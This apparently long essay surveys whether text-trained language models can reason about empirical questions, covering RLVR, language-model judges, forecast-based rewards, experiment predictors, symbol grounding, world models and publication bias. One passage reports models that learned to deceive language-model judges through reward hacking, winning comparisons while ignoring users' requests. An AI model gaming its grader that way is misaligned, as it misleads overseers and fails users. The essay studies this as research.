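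Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they counted only successes with correct reasoning, the trained model came out ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, another language model judged the reasoning, with only spot checks by people. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. In one set, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved, so lucky guesses don't explain all of its successes.

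Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They followed individual problems during training and found that some which the original model had failed 256 times became solvable. More problems went from solvable to unsolved, so the total fell. Much of this loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, success on one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's 256-attempt score rose above the original's on difficult tests. Their version of RLVR gives each failure a reward of −1, so a model can learn even when all eight attempts fail, by making those attempts less likely.

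Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged only during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The dispute began with models' scores over many attempts, and those models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems that proved new theorems in 2026.

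This dispute matters less for empirical questions than for mathematics. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that losing problems a model solves only occasionally is harmful because repeated attempts and search with a verifier can turn them into solved problems. In mathematics, one correct proof in 256 attempts is enough, since a verifier can pick it out. A doctor with 256 answers about whether a drug will help a patient has no such verifier, and so needs a model that is usually right the first time. Both sides agree that RLVR improves first-attempt accuracy in fields where it has a verifier.

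### Language models as judges

The most flexible substitute for a verifier is another language model that grades the answers. The grader does not need to be able to do the task. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from an amateur one. She worries, however, that nothing guarantees a model's grades will track what the developer cares about, such as whether a chemical reaction will work.

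Grading is much easier when the judge has the correct answer to compare with. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, and o3 was right in 94 percent of them. The researchers also trained a judge that compares several answers and reasons about them before grading. Models trained with this judge did better than models trained with conventional reward models or rule-based checkers, including at following instructions, where no stored answer exists.

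A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor target for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model's grades as the standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those grades, then trained other models to earn high grades from the smaller judges. When these judges graded without reasoning, the models' grades from them kept rising while their grades from the large model fell, which is called reward hacking.

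Judges that reasoned before grading seemed to solve the problem, because the large model also gave high grades to the resulting answers. But when Liu and colleagues read these answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive language-model judges in general. One model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing test, even though its responses did not do what the user had asked. The two kinds of judge differed much less when they graded a fixed set of answers, so checking them beforehand would have given little warning.

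Training against a judge can also damage skills that the judge neglects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes such training for a model for Indian languages. When the user wanted English, the model used the right script in 98.6 percent of cases before the training and 24.5 percent afterward, when it often just copied the original text.

On many empirical questions, a judge model, like a human rater, may not have the correct answer. It can detect that an answer misreads a table or relies on a tiny sample. But if it was trained on the same journals as the model it is grading, it will reward that model for agreeing with those journals even where they are wrong.

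### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Developers can use real events to reward a model without relying on anyone's opinion. They can collect questions whose outcomes are now known, ask a model whose training data ends before those outcomes for probabilities, and reward it according to the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues tried this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using prediction market questions and news headlines. Their 14-billion-parameter model became at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1, and much better calibrated. This supports the feedback explanation, because the model improved at an empirical task after training on real outcomes.

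The supply of questions is limited. To prevent contamination, the developer can use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, paired with articles published before the outcome. Many of these questions become unusable when the developer moves to a model with a later cutoff.

Luck also weakens the lesson from each question. Wen and colleagues derive how strongly GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, favours sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

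$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If 30 percent of attempts are sound, the advantage is about 1.18 on a mathematics problem with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, but only 0.14 on a yes-or-no forecast where sound reasoning picks the right side 60 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 50 percent. This comparison is rough because the formula treats attempts as independent, while all the attempts at one forecast share the same outcome.

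The standard form of GRPO also trains models to be overconfident. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and a model answers 0.7 in half of its attempts and 0.8 in the other half. If the event happens, 0.8 gets the better Brier score by 0.05. If it doesn't, 0.8 gets the worse score by 0.15. On average 0.7 scores better, because 0.7 × 0.05 is less than 0.3 × 0.15. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when two scores are equally common, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. So 0.8 gets +1 on 70 percent of such questions and −1 on only 30 percent, and training favours it. The same would happen with 0.9 against 0.8, so the model drifts towards certainty. Bereket and Leskovec observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), in tests that included data from biological experiments, and fixed it by removing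 the division.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Experiments also provide real feedback, but they usually cost too much for RLVR. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost for research on language models in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. In their example, a model proposes changes to how a small language model is built and trained, and its reward is the resulting improvement. With 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, training the proposing model would require 25,600 measurements. Each measurement means training a small model for about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, so the total is 1,152,000 chip-hours, or more than $16 million.

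Their system, LM2LM, replaces almost all of these runs with predictions. GPT-6-sol, whose parameters stay fixed, reads each proposal along with records of 100 real experiments and predicts the gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that such records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.51 to 0.77. The model that LM2LM trains, Qwen3.8-27B, receives the predicted gain as its reward, with penalties for unworkable or repeated proposals. At three points during training, Lin and colleagues ran 31 to 38 of the predictor's highest-rated current proposals and added the measured results to its records. In all, they ran 200 experiments, while the predictor provided rewards for about 24,600 proposals.

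They then tested the trained model on ten tasks it had not practised on, and measured the real effect of every proposal. Some tasks involved ordinary language models and others diffusion models, which start with hidden tokens and gradually fill them in. Gains are reductions in prediction error, measured in different units for the two kinds of task.

| | Qwen before training | GPT-6-sol | GPT-6-sol with 300 records | LM2LM |
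|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models: average gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) | −7.94 | 6.51 | 6.15 | 17.06 |
| Ordinary models: share of proposals that did harm | 70.4% | 52.5% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary models: situations in which LM2LM did better | 93.3% | 56.7% | 51.7% | – |
| Diffusion models: average gain (hundredths of a nat per token) | −4.18 | 1.98 | 4.94 | 7.10 |
| Diffusion models: situations in which LM2LM did better | 100% | 83.3% | 72.2% | – |

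LM2LM had the largest average gains, and its training cost about $56,000. But on ordinary models it beat GPT-6-sol in only 56.7 percent of situations. Much of its lead came from the Qwen3 family of models, where it gained 67.6 on average, compared with 20.2 for GPT-6-sol. On the NanoChat family, its proposals did harm on average, and it lost to GPT-6-sol in about 70 percent of situations. Familiarity with Qwen3 experiments doesn't explain its lead on that family. When Lin and colleagues removed Qwen3 from the training and the records, LM2LM still gained 53.7 on it, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6-sol with records.

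The most important result for text-based judgment is that a predictor that never received new measurements became worse than chance over an extended run. Lin and colleagues measured how often this predictor and a corrected one picked the better of two proposals, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The uncorrected predictor's accuracy fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent by the end of the run, when the corrected predictor's was still 61 percent.

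The proposals changed while the uncorrected predictor stayed the same. Training makes highly rated proposals more common, including those the predictor overrates. One proposal changed how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update to its parameters. The predictor had no record of this change and predicted that it would help, but it did harm. Without corrections, the share of NanoChat training proposals that included the change rose from about 30 to 79 percent. In the corrected version, the researchers tried it seven times, it made results worse in five, and its share fell to 8 percent. The predictor keeps ranking overrated proposals like this one above better ones as they become more common, so its accuracy can fall below chance. *MLE-World* (2026) found a related weakness in a trained predictor of machine-learning results. When trained only on programs that ran properly, the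 predictor was least accurate on buggy ones, where accuracy matters most in a search for better programs.

The choice of measurements matters too. When Lin and colleagues tested randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain on ordinary models fell from 17.06 to 10.84. In one random test, a change that usually did harm happened to help, and the predictor then recommended it elsewhere. Even without later corrections, a version that started with 200 records gained 14.76, more than twice as much as GPT-6-sol.

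These results suggest that a model's judgment, formed from text and a few records, is useful for choosing among ordinary proposals. It becomes much less reliable when another model has trained for a long time to get high ratings from it, as also happened with the judges in Liu and colleagues' work. New measurements of the most highly rated ideas can prevent much of the damage, and 100 were enough here.

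Machine-learning experiments suit this method unusually well. Text and code can describe the whole set-up, the result is a single number, and repeated runs give nearly the same result. LM2LM's average gain on ordinary models was about seven times the typical variation between runs. The test models all had fewer than 500 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the same changes would help a leading model. An automated chemistry laboratory might offer similar conditions if its measurements are quick and repeatable. Medicine is much harder because patients differ in ways that the records omit, and three rounds of correction from five-year trials would take 15 years. In macroeconomics, researchers cannot run 31 tax cuts to test their predictions.

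## Whether text carries enough of the world's structure

Practice and feedback can only help a model use the information it has. According to the strong version of the text explanation, even unlimited text would lack information that a model needs to reason well about empirical matters.

One argument holds that a model trained on text can imitate empirical reasoning but can't really do it. The argument has three premises. The first is that such a model receives only the form of language, meaning the written marks and their order. The second is that reasoning about empirical matters requires knowing what the language is about. The third is that nobody could work that out from form alone, however much of it they had.

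### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a computer that handles only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the search never leads outside the dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might still succeed by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts sometimes do. Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way, and added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

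Harnad's remedy was to connect some words to the senses. A system that can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then recognize a zebra at first sight. The connection between words and the things they refer to is called grounding, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a learner has to ground directly to learn the rest from definitions. In 2016 Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues put the smallest sufficient set at about 1 percent of a dictionary. So on Harnad's account, a learner can get nearly all of its vocabulary from text, but only if it has already grounded the other 1 percent directly.

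Harnad was writing about the rule-based AI of the 1980s, and expected neural networks to provide the link to the senses. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only model has no senses to link to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) therefore asks Harnad's question about the lists of numbers these models use to represent words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, and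 when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, vague praise is enough to satisfy her. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with the sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't help.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers. Text-only chatbots were giving sensible ones by the end of 2022. This makes the octopus a bad guide to what text-trained systems can do, though it doesn't refute the claim about meaning. The quantity of text mattered a great deal in practice, even though Bender and Koller held that it was irrelevant to their point, because the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only the conversation of two islanders.

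### Text as testimony

A text-only model receives only the form of language, but what people observe and do helps shape that form. Cookbooks give similar boiling times for eggs because many people have boiled eggs, and a model that learns to predict those times has learned something about eggs. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) expresses this idea mathematically by treating each sentence as a random draw from a distribution that depends on everything the members of a society have sensed and done. On this view, a body of text is a huge, indirect sample of human observation.

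What people write depends on fashion, error and deceit as well as on the facts, so a model may learn that people say goldfish have a three-second memory without learning that the claim is false. A person can sometimes check by watching a goldfish, but a text-only model can only compare accounts and look for signs that a writer was in a position to know. Historians work in much the same way because they can't observe the past, and they still correct many false accounts.

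People also learn most of their facts from others. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Moon, and nobody remembers the day they were born. The best evidence about how much people can learn from testimony comes from people born blind. According to *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) describes experiments in which blind and sighted adults gave virtually indistinguishable ratings of the similarity between visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

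Blind people's knowledge of colour has gaps where people have little reason to mention it. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural kinds, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of objects whose colour has no function.

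These findings are good evidence that people can learn from words about a whole sense they lack. They are weaker evidence about a learner with no senses, because a person born blind knows from touch and hearing what an object is, what "near" means and how things change when someone acts. Harnad could accept all of them, since they follow the same pattern as his zebra example.

### Does reasoning require grounded words?

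Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether a model means anything by its words. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that they probably do, because words get their reference from the history of a community's use of them. In their example, Luke sees the name "Peano" in a single sentence and can then use it to refer to Peano, even if he knows nothing else about him. But because reference requires so little knowledge, Luke can refer to Peano and still be hopeless at answering questions about him.

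In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts in a thinker's mind. If so, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because we can't tell from its training data. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) observes that this kind of theory fits logical words best. The rules for reasoning with "and" plausibly give its whole meaning, and the word doesn't name any object in the world, but it is much less clear that rules of inference give the whole meaning of "horse".

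Language-technology researchers have also been split. In a 2022 survey cited by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" to stay out of verbal disputes.

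The test of an answer to an empirical question is whether it is right, and that doesn't obviously depend on who supplies the grounding. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's test results and a model infers that two of the patient's drugs are interacting. The doctor connects the words to the patient, and the model works out how the claims relate to each other. Harnad himself wrote in 1990 that grounding is a problem for theories of the human mind and not for AI in general, and that if symbols alone produce the desired performance, there is no reason to demand more. He suspected, though, that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and vision.

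The division of labour fails when the person can't put the relevant thing into words. A patient who describes a rash as "red and a bit bumpy" has left out most of what a dermatologist would see, and a model trained on every dermatology textbook can't recover it. The model may not detect that the description is inadequate. So grounding matters much more for recognizing things than for reasoning from a good description of them.

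### When relations among words match relations among things

The remaining claim is that nobody could recover the world's structure from form. The main reply is that relations among words can mirror relations among things. Writers use "red" and "orange" in more similar ways than "red" and "green", and mention Lyon with Marseille more often than with Osaka. A learner who noticed only these patterns could build a rough colour wheel or map without having seen either.

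Structure alone can't tell a learner which direction is which. Rotating a map of unlabelled dots doesn't change the distances between them, so those distances don't determine which way is north. A learner might know how all the directions relate to each other and still need someone to point out one or two.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few such hints are enough. They gave models small text grids containing an object, with a handful of examples showing what a word such as "left" meant there, and then tested them on related words not in the examples, such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, the 2020 version of GPT-3, often generalized correctly. It also did so when the researchers rotated the grid, which changed the direction each word referred to but kept the relations between the words. It did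 much worse when they assigned the words at random. This is what one would expect if GPT-3 had learned the relations from text and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues looked for the same kind of match inside models. They fitted a linear map between the models' internal representations of 18 English colour terms and a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look, then scored it against a randomized control. BERT and ELECTRA, two models of that period, scored between 0.74 and 0.78. Much simpler statistical representations of words scored 0.70 to 0.72, so most of the match did not require a sophisticated model.

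In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether language models and models trained on images represent the same items as most alike, for instance by comparing the language models' representations of captions with the image models' representations of the matching photographs. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match with a lot unexplained.

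### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Two prominent AI researchers reject text as a foundation for AI, for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of words. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that imitating people who have a model of the world is different from building one. He said language models can "predict what a person would say" but not "what will happen". He wants machines that continually learn from the results of their own actions. He also thinks next-word prediction gives a model no real goal, so nothing in its experience can show whether an action was better or worse.

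Sutton draws the line between words and events too sharply. Many documents describe a situation and then report what happened. If the last sentence of a chemistry paper begins "On heating, the solution turned", a model that predicts the rest is predicting both what the chemist wrote and what the solution did. Reinforcement learning also uses real outcomes already. Turtel and colleagues, for example, used it to train on forecasts whose outcomes were known. Sutton is right that ordinary text training scores a model against the report rather than the event, and that most models stop learning once developers release them.

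Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts more weight on what text leaves out. In a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". In 2024 he supported this with a calculation. A large model had then read about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second:

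$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{7} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

By this count, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model. Most of that data is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, although LeCun replies that a learning system needs this redundancy. Blind children are a bigger problem for the argument, because they miss nearly all of this data and still grow up to reason well about the world. But they do have touch and movement, so their case is stronger evidence against LeCun's arithmetic than against his conclusion.

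LeCun also made a testable prediction. In January 2022 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that no text explains that when you push a table, the things on it move too, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Chatbots soon answered questions about his example correctly. Success on the example alone is weak evidence because it had become famous, but models also correctly answer many unpublished variations. LeCun had underestimated how much unstated physics a reader can infer from stories in which people carry trays and spill drinks. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, partly from video.

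### What counts as a world model

People on both sides use "world model" loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer an exact definition. Take a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world, *w*, is the living room. An observation function α turns it into an input, here the camera image. The first part of the network, *f*<sub>1</sub>, turns the image into internal activity, and the rest of the network turns that activity into commands for the motors. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* can read a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, from the internal activity. If φ(*w*) is the true position on the plan, the condition is

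$$\varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

In practice, a good match is enough. Both φ and *g* must be simple, because a sufficiently complicated *g* could itself compute the position from the image, so finding such a *g* would reveal nothing about the network. Researchers usually require *g* to be linear. They train such a function, called a probe, on part of the data and test it on the rest.

A network can pass this test trivially, so Li and colleagues add three conditions. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input. It is emergent if the output doesn't already contain the state, as it would if the network's task were to report the robot's position. It is causal if the network uses it, which researchers check by altering the internal state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

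Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another.

The definition concerns how a system works, not how well it performs. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table plays perfectly but has no model of the game. The definition covers only the current state of the world. A forecaster also needs to know how states change, which Li and colleagues leave for later work.

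### Maps, board games and planets

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's 2023 study is the best-known search for a world model in a language model. They fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. With the largest model, the probe explained about 91 percent of the variation in location for places around the world, but only about 36 percent for places within New York City. Similar probes recovered when historical figures had lived and when songs, films and books had come out.

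Li and colleagues are not convinced that this shows a learned world model. Simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so the network may have inherited the map from its input. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered an approximate map of American cities in 2009 from the way newspapers mention them together. Finding the map so easily supports the claim that text contains the world's structure, though it weakens the claim that the network did something clever.

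The clearest case of a causal world model comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on millions of games, recorded only as lists of the squares played, with no rules or description of the board. After training, the network proposed a legal next move more than 99.9 percent of the time. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could identify the contents of each square. With one hidden layer, its error rate was 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity as if one disc had changed colour. The network's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left alone. Later work found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs by whether they belong to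 the player about to move, rather than by colour.

Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas ordinary text about an economy or a patient does not fully determine the state of either. Even with Othello, Li and colleagues acknowledge, close study of the network showed that it also relies on various brittle rules of thumb.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much less coherent model in 2024. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks almost always proposed a legal turn and found a valid route. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets at impossible angles. When they forced detours on about 1 percent of turns, one network's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent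 to about 67 percent.

The training data was partly the cause. A network trained only on the shortest routes did badly, while one trained on random walks learned a far more accurate map and handled detours. The shortest routes don't include what happens after a wrong turn. Much written evidence has the same defect, since much of it comes from skilled people describing things that went to plan.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, this would have been easy, but the forces it predicted were wrong. The formula that fitted them best made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers also gave leading language models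 of the time a similar task with bare numbers. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, but their answers implied wrong laws too.

So a system can predict very well on familiar questions without having found the structure it would need to answer new ones. This is more worrying for empirical reasoning than for trivia, because people usually want an answer about a case that differs from those on record. However, the taxi and orbit networks were small, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. They show that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of the world, but they don't show that a large model trained on a wide range of text, including street maps and Newton's *Principia*, will lack one.

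A more recent paper, *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026), compares language models with systems that have an explicit world model. The researchers invented a game called FLUX and wrote its rules in plain English. They then turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. The agents won about 79 percent of their games, while leading language models given the game as text won about 11 percent. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state of play.

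This comparison isn't fair, since the agents had practised the game and the language models hadn't. It also doesn't support the view that text leaves out too much. The researchers built the simulator from the written rules, so the text must have contained nearly everything needed to play. The language models lacked a reliable way to keep track of the game's state. A model that can write and run programs could try to build the simulator itself.

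### The 2026 theorems

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) formalizes the claim about form. A speaker intends a meaning *M* in a context *C* and produces an utterance *U*. The context is everything apart from the current utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they have already said. A listener who shares the context usually recovers the meaning. Cheng and Cotterell ask how often someone could recover it from *U* alone.

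They measure uncertainty by entropy, written *H*, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely options. The uncertainty that remains once we know the utterance has two parts:

$$H(M\mid U) = H(M\mid U,C) + I(M;C\mid U)$$

The first part is ambiguity that remains even in context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is small because people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context reveals about the meaning beyond what the utterance does. Their first theorem covers a finite number *k* of possible meanings. If *p* is the chance of recovering the right one, then

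$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M\mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(k-1)}$$

where *H*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and holds for any way of processing the utterance. A perfect model with unlimited training data could not exceed the limit.

Suppose somebody says "Got any gum?" to one person in a group of five, and the wording leaves two of them equally likely to be the one addressed. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and log<sub>2</sub>(4) is 2, so the theorem limits the chance of naming the right person to at most about 0.83. The best achievable chance is actually 0.5. The theorem's upper limit can therefore be well above the best achievable result.

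The second theorem deals with meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, and puts an upper limit on the chance of guessing within a distance ε of the right one. Cheng and Cotterell choose reference points at least 2ε apart and argue that anyone who can guess within ε can also name the nearest reference point, which reduces the problem to the finite case. This step seems to have a gap, because if the intended shade lies halfway between two reference points, a guess can be very close to it and still be nearer to the wrong reference point. The theorem may need a correction for such cases, but the gap doesn't affect the finite version.

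Cheng and Cotterell tested the finite version on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often omit pronouns, and did so in about a fifth of these lines. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. The calculated ceiling was about 0.93. A simple rule that used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 0.85. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also learned from images, did little better. The continuous version used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colour chips to another player. The ceiling for guesses within a distance of 0.2 was 0.70, and every model stayed below it.

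These results limit what anyone can learn about a speaker's intention from a single utterance, not what a model can learn about the world from a large body of text. The subtitle models received each line on its own because the theorem counts earlier conversation as context. But much of this context is also text. For example, if the next line is "No, I finished mine yesterday", the reader learns who was being asked.

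The same inequality applies to an empirical question if *M* is the answer and *U* is everything ever written. It then implies only that nobody can reliably extract an answer that the written evidence doesn't determine, a limit that applies equally to a human scholar working from the same texts. How much uncertainty those texts leave about minimum wages or a new drug is itself an empirical question, which the theorems don't cover.

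They do matter when a document has lost its context. A note in an old case file that reads "he was there again" may have been clear to the officer who wrote it, but even a highly intelligent reader can't work out who "he" was if nothing else in the file helps identify him.

Alaswad and colleagues raise the related concern that many different states of the world fit the same description, so text alone may not determine which of them is real, and more text of the same kind may not help. They are right, but some text narrows the possibilities more than other text. Eyewitness accounts of a car crash fit many possible speeds, while a written measurement of the skid marks fits far fewer. Whether written observations can separate cause from correlation is a harder case of the same problem.

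### What nobody wrote down

Text also omits things for reasons unrelated to the nature of language. People rarely state what everybody knows. In a 2013 count of a very large collection of text, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found the word "murdered" several times as often as "blinked". Writers also seldom mention shape, which makes it hard to learn from text, as Chatterjee and Schockaert (2023) note in *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4*.

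Models can pick up these distortions. In 2021 Cory Paik and colleagues asked people about the typical colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with text and with the output of language models. The models' output was closer to the skewed picture in the text than to people's answers, and models also trained on images matched people's answers more closely. In current models, training on more text and on images has mostly closed this gap for everyday objects. The gap is likely to persist for subjects that have no pictures and that few people write about, such as the daily routine of a small factory.

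Missing results are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether something works. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared what American regulators knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The regulators had 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published all but one of those 38. They left out 22 of the other 36, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published only 3 as failures. So 94 percent of the published trials seemed to favour the drug, while the regulators had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. Even a perfect reader of the journals would have been badly misled, although the missing information was written down in the regulators' files.

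Experiments that find nothing often leave no written record. Annie Franco and colleagues traced 221 social-science experiments run through one American survey programme, which gave them a complete list of what researchers there had tried. In their 2014 report, studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, mainly because researchers hadn't written up the null results. A model can learn that such gaps are common and give less weight to small, striking findings, but it can't learn which particular experiments found nothing.

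Text often leaves out practical skill too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one. One requirement turned out to be that a certain electrical lead had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered, so nobody had thought to write it down. Once somebody noticed, it could be explained in a single sentence. A good deal of "tacit" knowledge is probably like this, unwritten but possible to write down, although reading alone can't give someone a surgeon's manual skill.

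Finally, some quantities were never measured. The United States had no regular survey of unemployment before 1940. The economist Stanley Lebergott later estimated annual figures for the early twentieth century, filling the gaps between censuses by assuming that employment rose and fell in step with output. His figures showed unemployment swinging much more widely before the Depression than after the Second World War, and many economists took this as evidence that postwar policy had made the economy more stable. In 1986 Christina Romer applied Lebergott's method to the postwar years, for which real data existed. The resulting figures swung about as widely as the early ones, so most of the apparent improvement came from the method. Romer worked from Lebergott's published description of his method, and a model that read it carefully might have raised the same doubt. But neither could have learned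 from text how many Americans were unemployed in 1905, because nobody had measured it.

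## Cause and effect learned from text

Most empirical questions people care about concern causes. A minister who asks about a tax cut wants to know how it affected employment, and a rise in employment afterwards doesn't settle that. Written records mostly report what happened, so a reader has to infer what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

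Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop the mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions at the first level are about observation, such as what share of patients who received a treatment recovered. Statisticians write this as *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of outcome *y* given that we see *x*. Questions at the second level are about intervention, or setting a variable from outside, such as what share of patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the treatment. Pearl writes this as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)). Questions at the third level are counterfactual, meaning they are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died after surgery would have lived without it.

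Observation and intervention can give different answers because of confounders, which are common causes of two variables. For example, hospital patients whom a priest visits die more often than other patients, but sending priests to more wards wouldn't cause more deaths, because severe illness leads to both the visits and the deaths.

Even a perfect experiment may leave a counterfactual question open. Suppose a large randomized trial finds that each of two drugs cures half of all patients, and we want to know whether the second drug would have cured a patient whom the first failed. It would not have if both drugs cure the same people, and it certainly would have if each drug cures exactly the people the other fails, but the trial's results would be the same in either case.

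### The kidney stone data

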